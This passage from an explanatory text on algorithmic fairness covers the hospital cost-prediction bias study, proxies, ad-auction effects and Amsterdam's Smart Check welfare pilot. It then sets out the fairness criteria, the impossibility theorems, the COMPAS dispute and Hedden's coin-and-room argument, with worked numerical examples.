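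The tool predicted patients' costs for the coming year about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and partly to how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. So although the tool predicted spending accurately, its scores understated how ill Black patients were.

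To test whether the target was responsible, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 per cent.

| Model trained to predict | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
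| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the models' ability to find expensive or sick patients changed much less. All three targets would have seemed reasonable to a hospital that hadn't checked the results by race.

The study is more often quoted as finding that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That estimate comes from a simulation that used illnesses already on record to replace healthier white patients with sicker Black ones. A model that has to predict illness in advance can't match it, so the 26.7 per cent figure is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

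Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who entered the programme. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if patients with the same scores had been drawn at random, and 26.9 per cent if doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers worked together to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

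This remedy was available because hospitals record illness as well as spending. Other organisations have less useful data. Police forces record arrests, which depend partly on where officers patrol, and employers record supervisors' ratings, which may reflect prejudice. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The hospital tool did not use race. Many organisations hope to avoid discrimination by leaving out the protected attribute, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness". It fails when the remaining data contain proxies, which are variables that carry information about the attribute.

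Suppose past loan officers approved 80 per cent of applicants in group A and 40 per cent in group B, regardless of where the applicants lived. Of the 100 people in group A, 80 live in the north of the city and 20 in the south. Of the 100 in group B, 20 live in the north and 80 in the south. A bank trains a model to copy the officers' decisions, but removes group membership from the data and keeps only the postcode.

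| | Group A: applicants | Group A: approved | Group B: applicants | Group B: approved | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 64 | 20 | 8 | 72% |
| South | 20 | 16 | 80 | 32 | 48% |

The model gives everyone in the north a score of 72 and everyone in the south 48. With a threshold of 50, the bank lends to everyone in the north and nobody in the south. It therefore approves 80 per cent of group A but only 20 per cent of group B, a wider gap than the officers produced. The officers ignored where people lived, but the model has learned to give the south lower scores because more of group B lives there. Including group membership in the model would have been worse, since it would have scored group A at 80 and group B at 40, and the bank would have refused everyone in B.

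Deleting the postcode as well might not help, because many weak proxies can add up to a strong one. If 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B shop at a certain store, guessing someone's group from that fact is right 60 per cent of the time. With 25 facts of the same strength, independent of one another within each group, guessing the group that most of them point to is right about 85 per cent of the time. A model can use combinations of facts that match the past decisions without predicting anyone's group as a separate step.

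Removing every proxy would often leave nothing useful. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) discusses a tool for parole decisions that ignores ethnic origin but uses previous offences. The number of recorded offences may reflect past racial bias in policing and whether the person accepted a plea bargain. Researchers may then have to choose between discarding all the data and keeping data they know to be biased. The accurate bank faces the same choice over income, because discrimination can lower it.

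Unawareness fails for a different reason in the hospital case. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so adding race to the model would have improved its cost predictions very little. The bias came from the choice to predict cost, and neither deleting race nor adding it would have removed that bias.

Ignoring an attribute also makes bias harder to detect. Because the university application form didn't ask about race, medical schools could not compare the success rates of different ethnic groups. The Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding the question, which Lowry and Macpherson thought ironic, since minorities would have to identify themselves to be protected.

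### The price of an audience

Unequal results can also arise when neither the designers nor the data single out a group. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and targeted it at both men and women. Men saw it 20 per cent more often than women did.

The algorithm likely showed the advertisement to fewer women because of price. Advertisers compete in automatic auctions to reach each user, and many of them want to reach younger women, which makes those women more expensive to reach. An algorithm that maximizes views for its budget will therefore buy more views from men, which are cheaper. Lambrecht and Tucker also tested other explanations, such as that women had ignored the advertisement and the algorithm had learned to stop showing it to them, or that it had picked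 up local attitudes to women's work. These did not account for the gap.

The researchers found the same pattern on other platforms. In a test on Google, $181 bought about 38,000 views by men and 29,000 by women, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021). The quoted article says it cost 19 cents to show the advertisement to a man and 20 cents to show it to a woman, but these must be prices per click, since $181 would otherwise have bought fewer than 1,000 views. On Facebook the price difference was a tiny fraction of a cent, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. A small difference in price can evidently have a large effect on who sees an advertisement.

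The companies that outbid the careers campaign may have been selling shoes or insurance, and had no reason to care who saw job advertisements. Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories fit this case poorly, because the bias is both technical, resulting from minimising cost, and emergent, depending on what other advertisers do. Inspecting the algorithm's code would not reveal it. The advertiser could correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women and paying more for the women's campaign, but it would first have to notice the problem, and the correction would require it to take sex into account.

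### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to guard against most of these failures when it designed Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. The city began the work in 2019, the year it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

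Caseworkers in Amsterdam review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the safeguards. The engineers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postcodes. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data-protection bodies approved the project.

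The model could not reject anyone. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, explains that one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would decide. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too readily.

Criticism from the Participation Council, which advises the city on behalf of welfare recipients, led the engineers to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment altogether. It argued that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

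The training data were a weakness. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so any prejudice among the investigators could have affected the results. The city admitted that deciding which cases were "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

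The city tested the first model by running it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, compares the results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens.

| Measure for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
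|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the measure in the second row because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of needless investigations. By that measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. However, the last row shows that flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken than flags on non-Dutch applicants.

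The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose investigators had found good reason to investigate 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones. Those 40 Western applicants and the 40 non-Western applicants who were cleared would each count as 1.25 people, and everyone else would count as 0.83. The rate would then be 50 per cent in both groups. Proxies for nationality would help the model less, because nationality would no longer predict the label.

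On the test applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap, which the city hadn't examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that equalising results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes.

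In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The table shows which groups each method wrongly flagged more often.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in testing | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| Sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

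The mismatch between the training data and real applicants probably explains the extra investigations. Suppose a fact about an applicant doubles the odds that her application deserves investigation. Her probability is then 67 per cent if half of all applications deserve it, but 13 per cent if only 7 per cent do. A model trained on the first population would score her at 0.67, above the city's investigation threshold of 0.56. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of mistaken flags.

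The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports doesn't identify a cause. The reweighting may have suited the earlier applicants but not the later ones. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged about 15 per cent of them, a gap of 22 per cent between the sexes would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The data are also open to some doubt, because the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

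Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Members of the project team had wanted perhaps another year to improve the model, but they could not confidently say that it did not discriminate. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

In April 2026, fairness researcher Hilde Weerts said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really identify discrimination after it has occurred, and that preventing it requires addressing its deeper causes. Amsterdam's experience partly supports her. Through testing, the city caught the first model's bias before it affected anyone, but it could not predict from those tests how the corrected model would behave. De Zwart objected to the choice of target and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people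 who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters that going back was also a decision, since the old process had its own biases. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2025 that the city had promised a study of human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

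## Group fairness criteria and why they cannot all be met

Amsterdam's first welfare model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants by one measure of group fairness and against Dutch applicants by another. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers have defined dozens of fairness measures. Most of the debate concerns five of them, and simple arithmetic explains why a system that meets one often fails another.

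### Five criteria

In the formulas below, G is an applicant's group and S is her score, written as a probability. As before, Y = 1 means she would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves her.

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates across groups, answers the complaint that people in one group get fewer loans. It needs no records of who repaid, which is useful when those records may reflect past discrimination. But it also ignores who would repay, so even a lender that never made a mistake would fail it if repayment rates differed between groups, as Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) point out in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. For example, if 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B would repay, such a lender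 would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B.

A lender can satisfy demographic parity even if it selects borrowers carelessly in one group. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes an organisation that selects carefully from one group and at random from the other. Suppose a lender approves 50 people from each group, using its scores in group A and choosing at random in group B. About 42 of the 50 borrowers in A would repay, but only 20 of the 50 in B. The lender's records would then show a gap of 44 percentage points in repayment rates, although the true gap in base rates is 20 points.

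Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and requires the same true positive rate in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This criterion gives the good borrower in group B what she wanted when she objected that the lender rarely refuses good borrowers in group A. But it does not limit bad loans, so a lender could meet it by approving 80 per cent of good borrowers in each group and still lend to all 60 people in group B who will default, even though a default can ruin a person's credit for years.

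Equalized odds closes that loophole by requiring equal false positive rates as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

This criterion addresses the complaint that a system's mistakes fall more heavily on one group. But Hans de Zwart warned in Amsterdam that equal rates between groups can hide unfairness within a group. If the lender refuses eight of the 40 good borrowers in group B, all eight could be disabled women. Checking every combination of traits is hard because an auditor would need a large sample from each resulting group. Wu and colleagues estimate that combining the usual survey categories for religion, race, country of origin and sexual orientation produces more than a thousand groups.

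Predictive parity starts from the lender's decision instead of the borrower's behaviour. Among approved applicants, the same share should repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. If 90 per cent repaid in group B and 70 per cent in group A, people in B might suspect that they had to meet a higher standard. But a lender can satisfy predictive parity while refusing nearly everyone in one group. Suppose 40 applicants in B would repay a loan. If the lender approves 60 people in A, of whom 48 repay, and five in B, of whom four repay, the repayment rate is 80 per cent in both groups, but 36 people in B who would have repaid are refused.

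Published formulas for this criterion are worth checking. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes it correctly in words but prints the formula for equal true positive rates. Usage also varies, and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applies the name to a stricter condition, which also requires that the same share of refused applicants in each group would have repaid.

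Calibration within groups concerns the score, before anyone applies a threshold. Among people in either group who score s, a share s should repay:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Without calibration, a score of 60 could correspond to different repayment rates in groups A and B, giving a loan officer a reason to treat people with the same score differently. But a lender can deliberately make scores less informative while keeping them calibrated. If 40 per cent of group B would repay, the lender could give everyone in that group a score of 40 and keep its detailed scores for group A. The scores would still be calibrated, but a threshold of 50 would exclude all of group B.

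A calibrated score also doesn't guarantee predictive parity. The lender's original rule, which approves everyone who scores 50 or more, achieves it only because the ratio of approved applicants scoring 90 to those scoring 60 is four to three in both groups. If group B had 15 people at 90 and 20 at 60 instead, about 73 per cent of its approved applicants would repay, compared with 77 per cent in group A.

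### Two lending rules

Suppose the lender gets better predictions and considers two new rules. In each group, Rule 1 approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default. Rule 2 also approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay, but it is set so that 80 per cent of approved applicants in each group repay.

| | Original rule: A | Original rule: B | Rule 1: A | Rule 1: B | Rule 2: A | Rule 2: B |
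|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 70 | 35 | 56 | 44 | 60 | 40 |
| Approved, would repay | 54 | 27 | 48 | 32 | 48 | 32 |
| Approved, would default | 16 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 67.5% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 13% |
| Positive predictive value | 77% | 77% | 86% | 73% | 80% | 80% |

Rule 1 satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity. Rule 2 satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails demographic parity. Under Rule 2, people who would default are also more than twice as likely to get a loan if they belong to group A.

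Both rules approve 100 people, of whom 80 repay and 20 default. If all the loans are the same size, the lender earns the same profit either way, so it can't use profit to choose between them. Compared with Rule 1, Rule 2 gives four more loans to people in A who will default and four fewer to people in B who will default.

### Why the error rates differ

A short calculation shows why Rule 2 could not have equal false positive rates. Take a group of n people with base rate p.

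- The number of approved people who would repay is n × p × TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate.
- The number of approved people who would default is n × (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate.
- If PPV is the share of approved people who repay, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV bad loans for every good one. At 80 per cent, that is one bad loan for every four good ones.

Multiplying the number of good loans by that ratio must give the number of bad loans. Cancelling n and dividing by 1 − p gives:

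FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Under Rule 2, the last two terms are 20/80 and 80 per cent for both groups. The first is 60/40 in group A and 40/60 in group B, so the false positive rates are 30 per cent and 13 per cent. A better model could not make these rates equal while the other two rates stayed equal.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this identity to prove that when base rates differ, a yes-or-no prediction with equal positive predictive values generally cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. All three can match if base rates are equal, though they don't have to. They can also match when base rates differ if prediction is perfect, or if the positive predictive value is 100 per cent in both groups, because the false positive rate is then zero in both. For example, a lender that approved half the good borrowers in each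 group and nobody else would have the same three rates for both groups, even though it rejected the other half of the good borrowers.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result about three conditions on scores: calibration within groups, equal average scores in both groups for people who have the predicted trait, and equal average scores in both groups for people who lack it. The lender's original model is calibrated but fails the other two conditions. Good borrowers average 74 in group A and 60.5 in group B, while people who would default average 39 in group A and 26 in group B.

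To see why no model could meet all three conditions here, let x be the average score of people who would default and y the average score of people who would repay, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who would repay. The scores must therefore satisfy two equations:

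Group A: 40x + 60y = 60

Group B: 60x + 40y = 40

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the model must predict perfectly, giving a zero to everyone who will default and a one to everyone who will repay. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and many solutions would exist. The simplest is to give every applicant the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help the lender distinguish applicants who will repay from those who will default.

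Neither proof depends on how anyone makes the predictions, so the same limits apply to loan officers and judges. Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of carrying it must either be miscalibrated for one sex or give one sex higher average scores among carriers or among healthy people.

There is a partial way out. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) notes that the conflict arises when a single output has to satisfy every condition, and proposes calibrating the scores while equalising the error rates of the decisions that follow from them. The lender could do this with its original model by making the scores cruder:

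| New score | Who receives it | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The 40 people in A who used to score 90 | 36 of 40 |
| 40 | The other 60 people in A | 24 of 60 |
| 80 | The 20 people in B who used to score 90, and 10 of the 15 who scored 60, drawn by lot | 24 of 30 |
| 23 | The other 70 people in B | 16 of 70 |

These scores are calibrated. With a threshold of 50, the lender approves 60 per cent of good borrowers and 10 per cent of defaulters in each group, so equalized odds holds as well. Predictive parity fails, because 90 per cent of approved applicants repay in group A and 80 per cent in group B. The lender refuses everyone in group A whose original score was 60, but approves two thirds of the people in group B with that original score.

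Demographic parity also generally conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. Under equalized odds, the groups' approval rates therefore differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. For Rule 1, this difference is 0.2 × 60 = 12 percentage points (56 per cent versus 44 per cent). The approval rates are equal only if TPR equals FPR, in which case people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would default.

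When base rates differ between groups, calibration conflicts with demographic parity. A group's average calibrated score must equal its base rate, so the groups cannot have the same distribution of scores. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that in this case no useful but imperfect score can meet more than one of three requirements across groups: the same distribution of scores, the same distribution of scores among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score.

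Predictive parity in its narrow sense does not conflict with demographic parity. The lender could approve 40 people in each group, 32 of whom would repay. It would then refuse 28 of the 60 good borrowers in group A but only 8 of the 40 in group B.

### The COMPAS dispute

These conflicts became widely known through the dispute over COMPAS. Matsui Smola and Smola trace the problem back to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and found that they could not all hold at once.

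For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, to get the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the scores that the county had used before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4 per cent of the matches were wrong.

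COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. It counted a person as having reoffended if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor offences. The table gives the results for Black and white defendants, including base rates and shares calculated from ProPublica's counts. A "positive" here is a prediction that someone will reoffend.

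| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on both error rates. Besides the gap in false positives, it pointed out that white defendants who reoffended were much more likely to have a low score than Black defendants who reoffended.

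Northpointe replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had used the wrong test. As Chouldechova recounts, the company argued for predictive parity and showed that defendants COMPAS rated high risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Anthony Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, argued for calibration and found that COMPAS satisfied it. Chouldechova's own analysis supports both replies, at least approximately, but it also supports ProPublica because the error rates differed at every threshold she examined.

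Both sides were therefore right about their own measure. Given the base rates in the data, COMPAS could not have passed both tests without being far more accurate. The identity shows roughly how much of the gap was unavoidable. If COMPAS had identified the same share of Black reoffenders as of white reoffenders, and its warnings had been equally reliable for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 38 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS gave medium or high scores to a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

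Some critics also objected to ProPublica's threshold, saying that only scores above 7 should count. When ProPublica counted only high scores, it still found a disparity, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to receive one wrongly.

Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the false positives either. Among people who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

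*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, which left it with too many reoffenders. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and changes the predictive values, which depend on that rate. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did.

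Chouldechova raises a more fundamental doubt about the data, which record arrests and so miss the many offenders who are never caught. According to FBI figures she cites, police solved 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another, the measured base rates could differ even if behaviour didn't, and every rate in the table could be misleading.

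### When small gaps are acceptable

The theorems concern exact equality, but few people would call a lender unfair because its error rates for two groups differed by half a percentage point. US employment regulators, for instance, use a loose version of demographic parity called the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of another's. Rule 1 narrowly fails this test, with a ratio of 79 per cent.

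Wu and colleagues propose a system for criminal justice that would minimise a weighted total of errors while keeping the false negative rates of any two groups within a small margin τ, such as 5 percentage points. They argue that allowing this margin makes a solution easier to find and can improve accuracy, but they report no experiments.

The proposal does not avoid the impossibility theorems, because it relaxes only one criterion, and a system can already meet that criterion exactly. The paper's formula for the total also counts only false negatives. A court could minimise it by rating every defendant as dangerous, which would make the false negative rate zero in all groups. The formula would need to include false positives, as an earlier version in the same paper does. The paper acknowledges another difficulty, which is that someone has to decide who benefits from the margin. In lending,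 a 5-point gap could add to the disadvantage of Black applicants or favour them because of their race, and the latter could be legally controversial.

It is harder to say whether several criteria can all hold approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if their three conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates must be close or the predictions must be nearly perfect. With ε at 5 per cent, their bound allows base rates to differ by up to 32 percentage points, so it does not constrain the lender, whose groups differ by 20. It would do so only if ε were below about 2.6 per cent. A similar theorem in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that the conflict eases gradually as the tolerance grows. Neither theorem is meant to give the exact limit.

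Bell and colleagues used a computer to look for that limit. They rounded rates to the nearest percentage point and counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that satisfied the identity in two groups. Allowing gaps of up to 10 points between the groups, instead of none, increased the number of combinations more than fiftyfold. When they allowed gaps of up to 5 points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

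They then searched five real datasets for sets of people that a fair system could have selected and in which 30 per cent were false positives.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Gap in base rates | Share of people a system could select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Sex | 3.3 points | Any |
| Long travel time, New York | Race | 20.6 points | 5–55% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | Sex | 45.3 points | 5–10% |
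| Ukrainian exam result | Sex | 6.4 points | None |
| German exam result, Ukraine | Urban or rural | 18.4 points | None |

This shows that suitable selections often exist, but not that a model could find them. The computer chose each set using everyone's actual outcome, which a lender or court doesn't know in advance. Bell and colleagues justify the step from selections to models by pointing out that some function can pick out any given set of people, if only by listing them. A function that only lists people would not help with new applicants.

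If the lender keeps roughly the accuracy of Rules 1 and 2, no adjustment will bring all three gaps within the 5-point tolerance, but two other kinds of rule would.

| | Very accurate: A | Very accurate: B | Very few loans: A | Very few loans: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Approved, would default | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
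| False positive rate | 10% | 7% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 92% | 89% | 80% | 80% |

The first requires the lender to make eight bad loans instead of 20 while approving just as many good borrowers. The second doesn't require the lender to get better at telling good borrowers from bad, but it means refusing four in five good borrowers. Its false positive rates fall within the tolerance only because both are small, and a person who would default is still more than twice as likely to get a loan if they are in group A. A tolerance measured in percentage points can therefore make a system look fairer simply because it selects fewer people. Bell and colleagues found that selecting fewer people made their criteria easier to meet, and they regard this as encouraging because many organisations have only a limited number of places or loans to give. That is reasonable for a tutoring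 scheme with 20 places, but meeting the criteria more easily would be a poor reason for a bank to lend less.

A 5-point tolerance would not have settled the dispute over COMPAS. If Black defendants had faced the same error rates as white defendants, about 70 per cent of the Black defendants with medium or high scores would have reoffended, compared with 59 per cent of the white defendants, an 11-point gap in predictive value. Chouldechova thinks accepting such a gap may sometimes be the best choice. Keeping the predictive values equal and matching the false positive rates instead would have meant missing around 70 per cent of Black reoffenders.

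Better prediction does not help with demographic parity. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. Rule 1 has no gap in error rates and a 12-point gap in approval rates, which is the minimum total for its accuracy. To keep the total to 6 points or less, the lender would need a rule whose TPR exceeds its FPR by at most 30 points. It could do this by applying Rule 1 to a random half of applicants and refusing the rest, which would leave 28 approvals in A and 22 in B. The minimum total rises with accuracy and reaches 20 points if predictions are perfect.

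The same is true of predictions that are numbers rather than yes-or-no decisions. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance to limit how far apart two groups' predictions may be. In its simplest form, this distance is the average amount one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's. For the lender's original scores, it is 20 points, the same as the gap in base rates. A limit of 5 points would force the lender to shift the two groups' scores by a combined total of at least 15 points, and the scores would no longer be calibrated.

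Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that whenever the data for two groups differ, a system that meets any finite list of criteria still fails some other criterion. Passing a list of tests therefore cannot prove that a system treats two groups identically in every respect. However, the unmet criterion may be only a statistical difference between the groups that no one would complain about.

All these results take base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead lets people change their behavior in response to the rule they face. It finds that a well-designed rule can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even when the groups start from quite different circumstances. The identity still holds, so such a rule must either bring the base rates together or eliminate false positives. A lender might bring the base rates together by charging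 group B less interest, since some people who would default on an expensive loan could repay a cheaper one.

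## Which group criterion fairness requires, if any

The impossibility theorems would be less troubling if fairness required only one of the conflicting criteria. A lender could then meet that one and would do nothing unfair by failing the others. Since about 2020 philosophers have argued over which criterion fairness might require, and some have concluded that it requires none of them.

### People, coins and rooms

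Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for criteria that a perfectly fair system could fail, because fairness doesn't require such criteria. People will always argue about whether a real system is fair, so Hedden invents one that nobody could object to.

Each person receives a random biased coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on each person's label as her score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores which room she is in, and no other method could be expected to predict better.

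| Room | Label | People | Coins that land heads | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | 9 | Heads |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | 1 | Tails |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Heads |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | Tails |

Half the coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm's results still differ between the rooms.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
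| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |

Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within groups. It fails the other ten, including demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The rates differ because the coins in room A are mostly easy to predict and the coins in room B are close to even. Nobody in room B has been treated unfairly because of her room, so Hedden concludes that fairness can't require any of those ten criteria. The result goes beyond the impossibility theorems, which apply when base rates differ.

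The example doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, and Hedden finds that requirement plausible because a score that corresponds to different probabilities in two groups seems to treat people differently on account of their group. But he doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and he accepts that failing one of the other criteria can be evidence that something is wrong.

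Calibration can also require a system to use group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that each coin in room A had a 10 per cent chance of heads and each coin in room B a 30 per cent chance. A system could then give calibrated scores only by taking the room into account. If fairness can't require both calibration and ignoring a person's group, Hedden would drop the requirement to ignore the group.

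### Whether coins and rooms are like people and races

A coin's label describes that coin alone, and someone could have worked it out by tossing the coin many times. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, point out that a court can't release a defendant a thousand times to see how often she reoffends, so it has to estimate her risk from what other people did. They compare a car insurer that sets a driver's premium from her own record with one that makes her pay for other people's driving by setting it from the accidents of people her age.

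Viganò and colleagues think that people have a claim to be treated as individuals, although other considerations can outweigh it. Predicting a person's behaviour from other people's data therefore needs a justification, which might partly be that the harm from mistakes is in proportion across groups. Equalized odds could be one way to ensure this. The coin example would then not apply to lenders and courts, because its scores need no such justification.

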